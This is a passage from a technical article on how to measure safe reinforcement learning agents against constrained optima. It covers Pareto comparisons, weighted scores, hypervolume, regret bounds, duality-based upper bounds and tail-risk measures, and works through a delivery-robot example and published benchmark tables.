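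Zero is not a natural starting point in the chemical plant either. The simulator charges 1.5 times the product's price for every unit of unmet demand, so an idle plant with no stock has a large negative reward. TRPO-Lagrangian's reward of −12.16 in RTNEnv might be considerable progress over such a plant, even though its gap of 103% makes it look worse than doing nothing.

### When the solver knows the future

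In the random version of SchedMaintEnv, an agent has to decide before it knows all the random outcomes, while the solver computes its reference with perfect foresight of them. No policy that obeys the constraints can beat this reference on average, and perhaps none can reach it. The reference is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum, like the bounds that theorists derive from duality.

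In the delivery example, foresight can raise the best return. Suppose the long route is congested on half of the trips, at random, and the robot finds out only on the way. A long trip earns 4 if the route is congested and 8 if it is clear, which still averages 6, so the best return under a cost limit of 2 remains 68. A planner who knew the congestion in advance would use the short route only for congested trips. Each short trip would then gain 6 instead of 4 over a long one, and the return would be 60 + 2 × 6 = 72.

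The best possible robot scores 94% against that reference because it cannot know the future. The size of this shortfall varies between tasks, so an agent with a 10% gap in a random environment may be closer to the best score achievable without knowing the future than an agent with a 5% gap in a fixed environment is to its optimum. The tolerance for violations raises the score by letting an agent earn rewards that the strict solver cannot. An agent's percentage in the random environment includes both effects, and their sizes are unknown.

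### From a filter to Pareto efficiency

A reward gap and a cost do not by themselves determine which method is best. In the 2025 version, Ramanujam and colleagues filtered the methods by cost, then chose the one with the highest reward among those left. If the lowest cost was zero, they kept every method with a cost below 25. Otherwise, they kept those within five times the lowest cost or within 25 units of it.

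In the blending task, this rule oddly selects P3O over TRPO-Lagrangian for 0.01 more reward, where the optimum is 1,800, even though P3O's cost is 42% higher. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have the lowest cost in that version, 190, so the rule keeps any method with a cost of up to 950. P3O has a cost of 270 and is selected because its reward is 0.04, compared with 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

The revised version replaces the filter with a joint measure of reward and violation. It has three steps:

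1. Keep only the Pareto-efficient methods, which are those that no other method dominates.
2. For each of 101 values of α from 0 to 1, score every remaining method by α × normalised reward − (1 − α) × normalised violation.
3. Choose the method that has the highest score over most of the range of α.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, define domination much as Ray and colleagues do. However, they compare policies on return and cost rather than return and cost rate, and they do not require either policy to be within the limit.

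In UCEnv, FOCOPS dominates six of the other seven methods. Only TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher reward, and its cost is higher too, so these two are Pareto-efficient. This comparison doesn't require normalising the rewards or knowing the optimum, and adding a constant to every method's reward would not change the result.

Pareto efficiency does not establish whether a method is acceptable. In GTEPEnv, the Pareto-efficient methods are OnCRPO, with a reward of −298 and zero cost, and DDPG-Lagrangian, with a cost of 689,140. In ASUEnv, four methods are efficient, all with costs above 11,000. FOCOPS ranks best there on the joint measure, with a cost of 11,748.

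### Weighing reward against violation

The second step is a *scalarisation*, which combines several objectives into one number. The weight α sets how much reward matters relative to violation, from α = 0, where only violation counts, to α = 1, where only reward counts. Ramanujam and colleagues avoid choosing one weight by trying 101 of them, but counting wins treats all these weights as equally important, so the preferences of a designer who cares only about reward count as much as those of one who cares only about safety.

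For example, suppose policy A has a return of 60 and a cost of 0, and policy B has a return of 80 and a cost of 5. Neither dominates the other. If the measure divides returns by 100 and costs by 10, the largest values possible in the delivery task, A scores 0.6α and B scores 0.8α − 0.5(1 − α). B scores higher when 0.2α exceeds 0.5(1 − α), which happens when α is above 0.71. A scores higher at 72 of the 101 values of α and B at the other 29, so A is the best performer.

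Ramanujam and colleagues warn against combining reward and cost without normalisation or weighting, because their scales can differ so much. Normalising them is necessary, but different methods give different results.

| Normalisation | A: reward, violation | B: reward, violation | B wins for α above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return / 100, cost / 10 | 0.60, 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Return / 100, cost / limit of 2 | 0.60, 0 | 0.80, 2.50 | 0.93 |
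| Lowest to highest among A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Lowest to highest among A, B and a robot that stands still | 0.75, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.80 |

The two policies tie in the third row, as any two Pareto-efficient methods would if the scale ran from the lower to the higher of their values. Adding a robot that stands still breaks the tie in A's favour, even though A dominates that robot and the first step removes it. The same happens with the real UCEnv results. FOCOPS beats TRPO-Lagrangian at 92 of the 101 weights if the scale covers all eight methods, but if it covers only these two, each wins at 50 and they tie at one. The 2025 filter would select TRPO-Lagrangian, because both costs are below 25 and its reward is 0.9% higher.

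Some Pareto-efficient policies do not score highest at any weight. Suppose we compare policy A with two robots. The first makes ten short trips, for a return of 100 and a cost of 10. The second makes two short and eight long trips, but skips one long trip in one episode out of three, for a return of 66 and a cost of 2. No weight gives the second robot the highest score, but it is the best of the three under a cost limit of 2.

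With a penalty of p per unit of cost, the three robots score 60, 100 − 10p and 66 − 2p. The third robot beats the overcautious robot, A, only if p is below 3, and beats the reckless one only if p is above 4.25, so no penalty ranks it first. Every α between 0 and 1 corresponds to some penalty, whichever scales the normalisation uses, so the measure always ranks either the overcautious robot or the reckless one first. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the set of results, and the third robot's result, (2, 66), lies slightly below the straight line from (0, 60) to (10, 100).

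Honari and colleagues want to train with a single number, a modified reward for which a policy with a higher total also dominates on return and cost. This cannot hold for every pair of policies. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but on any single number they either tie or one scores higher.

Ramanujam and colleagues write that their Pareto comparison avoids "heuristic scalarization". The first step, which lists the efficient methods, does avoid it. Choosing the best performer from that list requires the weights and the normalisation, and therefore a judgement about how much reward a unit of harm is worth.

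### Hypervolume

Another common summary in multi-objective optimisation is the *hypervolume*. With two objectives, it is the area of the region that a set of results dominates, up to a chosen reference point. It suits methods that produce several policies, such as one for each cost limit, because it summarises the whole set in a single number. A larger area is better, and adding an efficient policy can increase it but never reduce it.

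For a single policy, the region is a rectangle. Its width is the policy's return minus the return at the reference point, and its height is the cost at the reference point minus the policy's cost. With a reference point at return 0 and cost 10, policy A (return 60, cost 0) covers 60 × 10 = 600 and policy B (return 80, cost 5) covers 80 × 5 = 400. A method that includes both policies covers 700, because B adds a strip of width 20 and height 5 to A's rectangle.

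| Reference point (return, cost) | Area of A | Area of B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 600 | 400 | A |
| 50, 10 | 100 | 150 | B |
| 0, 30 | 1,800 | 2,000 | B |
| 0, 2 | 120 | 0 | A |

Which policy looks better depends on the reference point. Moving it to a return of 50 removes most of A's width, while moving it to a cost of 30 makes both rectangles taller and adds more area to the wider one. Rescaling the axes multiplies every area by the same factor, so it doesn't change the hypervolume ranking, though it can change the ranking under a weighted sum. Someone still has to choose the worst return and cost worth considering.

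Placing the reference point at the cost limit, as in the last row, gives unsafe policies a hypervolume of zero, but it also gives zero to the best safe delivery policy. That policy has a return of 68 at cost 2, which uses the whole allowance, so its rectangle has no height. Policy A therefore ranks above it, with a hypervolume of 120.

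## Regret and upper bounds: measuring the gap to an optimum nobody has computed

Theoretical work on constrained learning measures an agent's shortfall by subtraction instead of division. Its main measure is *regret*, the gap between the constrained optimum and what the agent achieved, summed over all the episodes in which it learned. Let R* be the constrained optimum and π_k the policy the agent uses in episode k. Over K episodes, with one cost limit d,

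reward regret = sum over k of (R* − R(π_k))

constraint regret = sum over k of (C(π_k) − d)

Both sums use each policy's expected return and expected cost, not the totals observed in individual episodes. If the delivery robot follows policy A for 1,000 episodes, its reward regret is 8,000 and its constraint regret is −2,000. For policy B, the figures are −12,000 and 3,000.

A difference and a percentage have opposite weaknesses, as policy A shows.

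| Change to the reward | Return of A | Constrained optimum | Share of the optimum | Gap per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 68 | 88% | 8 |
| Charge of 5 per slot | 10 | 18 | 56% | 8 |
| Every reward doubled | 120 | 136 | 88% | 16 |

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the gap, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Rescaling the reward also rescales the gap, so regret has a unit, and averaging it over tasks with different units makes no sense. Theorists usually deal with this by assuming that every per-step reward and cost lies between 0 and 1.

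Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with the number of episodes, K. An agent that settles on a policy with a fixed gap has regret that grows in proportion to K. If regret grows more slowly than K, it is called *sublinear*, and the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero. One example is regret that grows as √K, written Õ(√K), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Safety Gym's cost rate is a practical measure similar to constraint regret, but it also counts cost within the limit.

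### How a proof bounds an unknown gap

Reward regret is measured against the optimum R*, which nobody knows when learning starts. Researchers can still prove a bound on the regret, usually for an agent that plans as if the world were as favourable as its data allow.

Suppose the delivery robot knows the costs but has to estimate the rewards. From its data, it estimates that a short trip earns between 9 and 11 and a long trip between 5.5 and 6.5. If both rewards are at the top of their ranges, the best safe plan is two short and eight long trips, for a return of 2 × 11 + 8 × 6.5 = 74. As long as the ranges are correct, the true optimum cannot exceed 74, and the robot earns at least 2 × 9 + 8 × 5.5 = 62 by following this plan. Its return is therefore at most 12 below the optimum. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the true optimum, which is 68.

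The intervals typically narrow in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the gap in episode k is at most 12/√k, the total gap over K episodes is at most 24√K. Many √K rates in this field come from such a sum. The full proofs also have to handle unknown costs and transition probabilities.

Reporting the regret of an actual run requires a value for R*, which is easy to compute in small problems. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) plots the regret of several algorithms on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. On a Safety Gym task, R* is unknown, so neither the regret nor the percentage of the optimum can be calculated.

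The proven bound is usually far above the regret that occurs, so it can't replace a measurement. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a bound on constraint regret of order √(NSAH⁴K) + S²AH³, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes and N the largest number of states that can follow any one action. If S, A, H and N are all 5, and the factors hidden by the order notation are taken as 1, the bound is about 280√K + 15,625. No policy in such a problem can exceed its limit by more than 5 per episode, so the bound is no tighter than the trivial 5K until K reaches about 8,200.

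### Violations that cancel

Under both regrets, a good episode can offset a bad one. Suppose the delivery robot alternates between episodes with four short trips and episodes with none.

| Episode | Return | Cost | Reward gap | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short, 6 long | 76 | 4 | −8 | 2 |
| 10 long | 60 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Average | 68 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both regrets are zero after any even number of episodes, although half of the episodes break the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta pointed out this problem in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), and later papers call it the cancellation of errors. Replacing every negative gap with zero before summing prevents it. The result is called *strong regret*, and the original version *weak regret*. The alternating robot's strong reward regret averages 4 per episode and its strong constraint regret averages 1, so after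 1,000 episodes they total 4,000 and 1,000.

Cancellation is a practical problem because Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, tend to alternate in this way. They raise and lower a penalty on cost during training. Theorists call them *primal-dual* if they improve the policy slightly between penalty changes, and *dual* if they compute the best policy for each new penalty. In the delivery task, the penalty can hover around 4 forever while the policy jumps between ten short trips and ten long ones. The average over all episodes approaches the constrained optimum, but the individual policies do not.

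In the 2024 simulation by Müller and colleagues, an ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. They compared it with a version that has a damping term. On the same runs, the ordinary algorithm did better on weak regret and the damped one did better on strong regret. The ordinary algorithm's weak reward regret could even be negative, because it earned more on average than the constrained optimum by breaking the limit.

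Part of the damping is a small bonus for randomness in choosing actions. With it, the delivery robot takes the short route with a probability that falls smoothly as the penalty rises, rather than switching completely at a penalty of 4. For a bonus of weight 1, ignoring the option of standing still, that probability is 20% at a penalty of about 5.39. The expected cost is then exactly 2, so the penalty stops changing. The bonus usually distorts the solution slightly, so the algorithm uses a smaller weight when it has more episodes to learn in.

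Strong regret rules out compensation between policies, but it judges each policy by its expected return and cost, so the outcomes of a single random policy can still compensate for each other. For example, the robot could toss a coin at the start of every episode and make four short trips on heads and none on tails. This would be a single policy with strong regrets of zero, although about half of its episodes would have a cost of 4.

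### Guarantees without cancellation

Efroni and colleagues proved that some algorithms achieve sublinear strong regret, but these must solve a linear program in every episode, which is slow for large problems. Their faster Lagrangian algorithms had guarantees only for weak regret, and they left open whether any Lagrangian algorithm could achieve sublinear strong regret. Later papers have answered this question for problems with finitely many states and actions.

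| Algorithm | Knowledge of a strictly safe policy | Regret after K episodes | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | | √K | No |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | | √K | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Has the policy and knows its margin | √K | No |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Such a policy exists | K^0.93 | No |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Such a policy exists, largest margin known | √K | No |

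A strictly safe policy is one whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The margin is the difference between the limit and the expected cost, which is 2 for policy A. If the cost limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, no strictly safe policy exists, so the last three results do not cover tasks in which the agent is allowed to cause no harm at all.

The 2023 algorithm begins by repeating its known safe policy until it has enough data. This causes no violations but adds to the reward regret. The number of episodes required can grow with the inverse square of the policy's margin, so a policy with half the margin may need four times as many. Afterwards, the algorithm solves an optimisation problem before each episode, which takes a fair amount of computation.

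The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues needs less computation and does not need to be given a safe policy, although the settings in its main theorem depend on the margin. Its rate is much weaker, with an exponent of 13/14 (rounded to 0.93). Halving the guaranteed average gap therefore takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a √K rate. They found the theorem's settings too pessimistic in practice and chose others by experiment for their simulation.

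Later in the same year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reached √K with a primal-dual method. Its penalty is zero if the current policy seems to respect the limit under optimistic estimates, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin of any policy. For the delivery robot, with rewards divided by 10 to fit between 0 and 1, the nonzero penalty is 11/2 = 5.5. An extra short trip gains 0.4, so the robot cannot gain by breaking the limit while that penalty applies.

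A bound on strong regret also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If the strong constraint regret is 1,000, at most 500 episodes can exceed the limit by 2 or more, since each contributes at least 2 to the sum. The alternating robot reaches this maximum. Müller and colleagues use this argument to show that the fraction of episodes with a violation above any fixed size shrinks to zero. A designer can also guard against smaller violations by running the algorithm with a slightly lower limit. In the delivery example, lowering the limit from 2 to 1.9 would reduce return by 0.4 per episode.

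None of these three Lagrangian results guarantees that every episode is safe. An agent with no prior information cannot know that an action is harmful before trying it. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) notes that most agents designed for constrained problems guarantee safety only after learning. His algorithm avoids violations during learning by starting from a simplified model of the safety-relevant part of the task. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that knowing a strictly safe policy in advance can eliminate violations. Without that knowledge, they bound the total violation, but Müller and colleagues (2023) list this Lagrangian guarantee among those that allow cancellation.

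Work from 2026 focuses on the final policy from training, because that is the one people deploy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of episodes needed before this policy is within ε of the optimum in reward and within ε of the limit in cost. For finite problems, it improves the rate from ε^−14 to ε^−6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384. It also covers some problems with very many states, if a limited number of features describes them well. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, so training can still do a lot of harm before reaching it.

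### An upper bound from any penalty

The penalties in Lagrangian methods also give an upper bound on the constrained optimum, which the comparisons in Safety Gym and DSRL lacked.

Choose any penalty λ of at least 0 and define

D(λ) = the maximum, over all policies, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so the term −λ(C(π) − d) is zero or positive, and the policy's penalised score is at least its return. This holds for the best feasible policy too. The maximum over all policies, safe or not, is at least as high as the score of that one policy, so

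D(λ) ≥ R*

This inequality, called *weak duality*, holds without assumptions about the shape of the problem. It reduces finding an upper bound to solving an unconstrained problem.

For the delivery robot, a short trip is worth 10 − λ after the penalty, and a long trip is worth 6. The best policy always takes the route worth more, and the formula then adds back 2λ for the allowance.

| Penalty λ | Best route | Bound D(λ) |
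|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 2 | Short | 80 + 4 = 84 |
| 4 | Either | 60 + 8 = 68 |
| 5 | Long | 60 + 10 = 70 |

Every value is at least 68, as the inequality requires. A penalty of zero ignores the limit and gives the unconstrained optimum, the usual upper reference in safe reinforcement learning. A moderately good penalty gives a much tighter upper bound. The best penalty, 4, gives the constrained optimum exactly. The best penalty does this for constrained Markov decision processes in general, a property called *strong duality*.

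Suppose a researcher knows only that D(5) = 70 and that the best safe policy found so far earns 64. The constrained optimum then lies between 64 and 70, so policy A earns between 60/70 (86%) and 60/64 (94%) of it. The actual figure is 88%. If the researcher used the unconstrained optimum as the upper bound instead of D(5), the range would widen to 60% to 94%.

The percentages still depend on where zero is set. With a charge of 5 per slot, A earns 10, the bound is 20 and the best known safe return is 14, so the interval becomes 50% to 71%. In absolute terms, A falls short of the optimum by between 4 and 10 points, with or without the charge.

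Researchers can often raise the lower end of the interval without further training. Because the limit applies to expected cost, choosing at random between a safe policy and an unsafe one can satisfy it. A robot that follows policy B in 40% of episodes and policy A in the rest has an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2 and an expected return of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68. The constrained optimum is therefore at least 68. With the upper bound of 70, A's return is between 86% and 88% of the optimum.

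The same calculation works on published results. On the Car robot's goal task in *Safety-Gymnasium*, with a cost limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 27.49 at a cost of 27.28, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 14.57 at a cost of 9.84. Running TRPO-Lagrangian in 86.9% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in the rest would give an expected cost of 25 and a return of 25.8. RCPO, which had the highest return within the limit among the methods listed earlier, earned 18.49, or at most about 72% of the constrained optimum. The costs are noisy, but even if TRPO-Lagrangian's true cost were 30, a feasible mixture would earn 24.3, and RCPO's share would be at most 76%.

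Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to deploying such mixtures because any single policy in the mixture may break the limit badly. That is a sound reason not to deploy them, but it doesn't affect the lower bound, since using a mixture's value as a reference doesn't require running it. A designer who requires every episode to stay within the limit needs a different constraint, under which neither 68 nor 25.8 is a valid reference.

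### The inner maximum

Weak duality guarantees an upper bound only for the true maximum in the definition of D(λ). The penalised return that a particular policy achieves can be lower than this maximum, so it may not be an upper bound.

With the same penalty of 5, the correct upper bound is 60 + 10 = 70. Suppose a researcher trains a robot on the penalised reward, and it learns to make nine long trips and stand still once. Its penalised score is 54 + 10 = 64. If the researcher reports this score as an upper bound, the policy with the best known safe return, also 64, appears optimal even though the true optimum is 68. Poor training makes the interval look narrower than it is, and the mistake is hard to notice because researchers hope for a narrow interval.

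Safety Gym's reference has this flaw. It uses unconstrained PPO to estimate D(0), and we can see that PPO failed on some *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks only because safe agents happened to get more reward.

When the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The penalty is part of the reward, so this is an ordinary unconstrained problem that can be solved by working backwards from the last step. The 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues attributes the popularity of dual methods to this. A researcher can repeat the calculation for several penalties and keep the lowest value.

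An upper bound on the inner maximum is also enough. With a penalty of 5, the short route is worth 5, the long route 6 and standing still 0, so no single trip is worth more than 6. Ten trips are therefore worth at most 60, and D(5) is at most 70. The general method uses a function that assigns each state an amount of future reward. If, for every state and action, this amount is at least the immediate penalised reward plus the expected amount for the next state, then the function's value at the starting state is an upper bound on the inner maximum. A neural network could supply the function, but someone would have to verify the condition for every state-action pair, and a simulated robot has infinitely many.

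Learning algorithms themselves don't need this precision. Lu and colleagues use the inner problem only to decide whether to raise or lower the penalty, and an approximate solution is enough for that. In their analysis, the work needed for a final policy with error ε grows like 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the inner problem accurately each time. If it instead takes K small steps on the inner problem between changes of the penalty (K here is not the number of episodes), the work grows like 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), so the exponent is 3.5 for one step and 2.75 for two. A single step is therefore enough for a proof of convergence, even though the penalised return after that step could be far below D(λ).

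With deep agents, a trained policy can supply only the lower end of the interval. The upper end has to come from elsewhere, such as an upper limit on the reward, an exact solution of a simplified problem known to be more favourable, or a verified function of the kind above.

### Gaps in combinatorial optimisation

Combinatorial optimisation has long used intervals like these. The solver in SafeOR-Gym keeps an upper bound for every group of plans it has not yet discarded. If stopped early, it still has the best plan found so far and the highest remaining bound. If their values are 64 and 70, no plan can beat the best one found by more than 6. Training an agent that earns 64 does not produce an upper bound on what other plans could earn.

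Solvers often express this gap as a percentage, which raises the problem of the zero point again. Zemel (1978) examined the choice of measure in *Functions for Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*. The 1981 article *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* returns to the question and states that a proper measure should be zero for an optimal solution, shrink as solutions improve, and give the same value to corresponding solutions of equivalent problems.

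Percentage error fails the requirement about equivalent problems. In any problem with yes-or-no decisions, one can swap the meanings of yes and no, which leaves the decisions the same but changes the objective by a constant. Suppose the delivery robot chooses a short or long route for each trip, and makes one short trip where two would be optimal.

| What the objective counts | This plan | Optimum | Percentage error | Difference |
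|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above that of ten long trips | 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Full return | 64 | 68 | 6% | 4 |
| Return relative to that of ten short trips | −36 | −32 | 12.5% | 4 |

All three rows describe the same plan for the same problem. The difference is the same in every row, but it would double if the rewards doubled. Dividing it by the distance from the optimum to the worst available plan (ten long trips) gives 4/8 = 50% in every row, and doubling the rewards would not change this percentage. The 1981 article proves that suitable measures exist for every class of zero-one problems and are unique up to monotone transformations, so any two of them rank solutions in the same order. Ausiello and Paschos's impossibility result does not rule this out, because the fraction in this example also uses the worst plan.

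A proven upper bound can be a poor reference if it is too loose to indicate where the optimum lies. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986) studies where to place a limited number of plants or bank accounts. It describes a family of cases in which the relative gap between a standard upper bound and the optimum approaches 100%.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the upper bound given by the best penalty equals the optimum, but only because policies may randomise. With a limit of 2.5, the lowest bound that any penalty gives is 70. The delivery robot reaches 70 by tossing a coin for its third trip, while routes fixed in advance earn at most 68. If a designer rules out random policies, the best remaining policy would appear to fall 2 points short of the optimum, even though no allowed policy could earn more.

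## Measuring how badly a limit is broken

The constrained optimum, its upper bounds and constraint regret all assume a limit on expected cost. Suppose the limit is 2 and two policies both average a cost of 2 per episode. One has a cost of 2 in every episode, while the other has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 20 in the tenth. Both are feasible, and if they earn the same return, they reach the same percentage of any optimum, with the same normalised cost and regret.

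Three measures describe how often and how badly a policy exceeds its cost limit. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. The *violation magnitude* is the average excess over the limit in those episodes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average cost in the worst share of episodes, such as the tenth with the highest costs.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
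|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2 | 2 |
| Violation rate | 0% | 10% |
| Violation magnitude | No violations | 18 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 2 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst half | 2 | 4 |

If the designer lowers the limit from 2 to 1.9, the steady policy's violation rate jumps to 100%, while the erratic policy's stays at 10%. The rate alone would mislead, because the steady policy's violations exceed the limit by only 0.1 and the erratic policy's exceed it by 18.1. CVaR needs no limit, but it depends heavily on the share of episodes counted as the tail.

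All three measures also need enough episodes. The erratic policy has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of completing ten evaluation episodes without a violation, in which case it appears to have zero cost. With the 20 episodes that DSRL uses, the chance is still 12%.

### How often and by how much

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the violation rate and magnitude over all training episodes, so its figures include harm done during learning, as Safety Gym's cost rate does. Its method is designed to reduce the swings of Lagrangian methods by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that estimates the disturbances acting on a system and cancels them. The method also lowers the target cost gradually from the agent's initial cost to the limit.

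They compare it with the ordinary Lagrangian update and a PID version, which also responds to the current size and trend of the violation. The next table shows the results of training PPO with each of the three versions on *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks with a limit of 25. Each cell gives the violation rate, the magnitude and the average cost.

| Task | Ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% / 59.8 / 84.1 | 85% / 45.3 / 69.0 | 50% / 14.8 / 34.2 |
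| CarCircle | 47% / 15.9 / 33.5 | 53% / 12.3 / 31.2 | 21% / 7.7 / 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 81% / 31.2 / 54.2 | 72% / 27.1 / 49.0 | 47% / 12.3 / 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 58% / 15.5 / 35.5 | 71% / 28.2 / 49.7 | 47% / 12.5 / 29.4 |

ADRC has the lowest values throughout, though it still broke the limit in 21% to 50% of training episodes. On CarCircle, the PID version broke the limit more often than the ordinary version but by a smaller amount, so their ranking depends on whether we measure rate or magnitude.

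The violation rate is most informative when the average cost is within the limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested final policies on the Swimmer velocity task.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with ADRC | 29.4 | 16.8 | 14% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 36.3 | 19.0 | 12% |
| TRPO with PID | 28.7 | 21.3 | 38% |
| PPO with PID | 30.1 | 22.4 | 28% |

All four keep their average cost within the limit, but TRPO with PID breaks the limit in more than a third of its episodes. It has a lower average cost than PPO with PID but a higher violation rate.

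The magnitude is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define it over violating episodes only, but their result for ADRC on CarButton doesn't fit that definition. If half of the episodes exceeded the limit of 25 by 14.8 on average and the rest used the whole limit, the average cost would be 25 plus about 7.4, or at most about 33 allowing for variation between runs. They report 34.2. The published magnitudes probably average over all episodes and count safe ones as zero, in which case ADRC's violating episodes exceeded the limit by about 29.5 on average. For the erratic policy, the magnitude is 18 over violating episodes only and 1.8 over all episodes.

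Averaging over only the violating episodes can also make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose an agent exceeds its limit by 1 in half of its episodes and by 9 in another tenth, so the magnitude is 2.3. If further training removes the mild violations, the magnitude rises to 9, but the average excess over all episodes, which is the rate times the magnitude, falls from 1.4 to 0.9. This average resembles strong constraint regret but uses the actual cost of each episode.

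### The worst tenth of episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the tail costs of five standard algorithms on three *Safety-Gymnasium* navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy *tail-safe* if this average is within the cost limit of 25. No policy was tail-safe, and the tail costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

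The next table has their results for PointGoal1. The last column, calculated from the two cost columns, is the worst tenth's share of all cost.

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst tenth | Share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
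| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

CPO is the only algorithm whose average cost is within the limit. Nearly three quarters of its cost comes from a tenth of its episodes, and the rest have an average cost below 6. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian have similar average costs, but PPO-Lagrangian's tail cost is 71% higher.

When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average bounds the tail only loosely, because the worst tenth of episodes can average up to ten times the overall average, as it does for the erratic policy. Applying the limit to the average of the worst tenth is much stricter, and ensures that at most a tenth of all episodes exceed it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of a violation directly, through what they call a value-at-risk constraint, and describe CVaR as a conservative bound for this purpose. A low violation rate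 does not ensure a low tail average. A policy with a cost of 100 in 5% of its episodes and 0 in the others has a violation rate of 5%, but its worst tenth averages 50.

A tail limit also has its own constrained optimum. With a limit of 2.5 on average cost, the delivery robot's constrained optimum is 70. If the same limit applies to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, the robot can take a third short trip in only one episode out of twenty, and the constrained optimum falls to 68.2. Measured against 70, even the best policy under the tail limit would seem to have room for improvement.

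Tetteh and Fleming also tried to make policies tail-safe on PointGoal1 with four kinds of stronger constraint, including penalties based on tail cost. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130. On the two locomotion tasks with the worst initial tails, several methods, including Lagrangian methods trained with a lower limit, produced tail-safe policies without losing most of the return. They suggest the results differed because episodes with both low cost and high return were frequent on the locomotion tasks and rare on the navigation tasks. Nobody has computed the best tail-safe return on PointGoal1, so the failure there could be due to the task or to the methods.

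### Unbroken stretches of harm

The total cost of an episode does not show whether the harm came all at once or in short spells. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give the example of an agent that should get close to the centre of a circle without entering a grey zone, where each step adds 1 to the total cost. Two runs have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe stretch is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. Eckel et al. consider the longer stretch more harmful. It is also less useful for learning, because the run with the shorter stretch stays near the zone's edge, where the agent can discover what is safe.

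Their measure is called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). In the form they use for their experiments, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each training episode, divide the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, which is the batch of episodes collected between policy updates, keep the highest of these fractions.
3. Split training into thirds and average the highest tenth of the rollout values in each third.

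With episodes of 50 steps, the two example runs would score 0.16 and 0.06.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, with three runs each: CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB and WCSAC. SAC-LB replaces the adjustable penalty with a smooth barrier near the limit, and WCSAC constrains the CVaR of cost. The tasks were four levels of Circle2D, a small environment built around the circle example, and three *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. The cost limit was 5 on Circle2D and 25 on the others.

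| Task | Algorithm | EMCC in each third | Cost rate | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| | WCSAC | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
| PointCircle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.73 |
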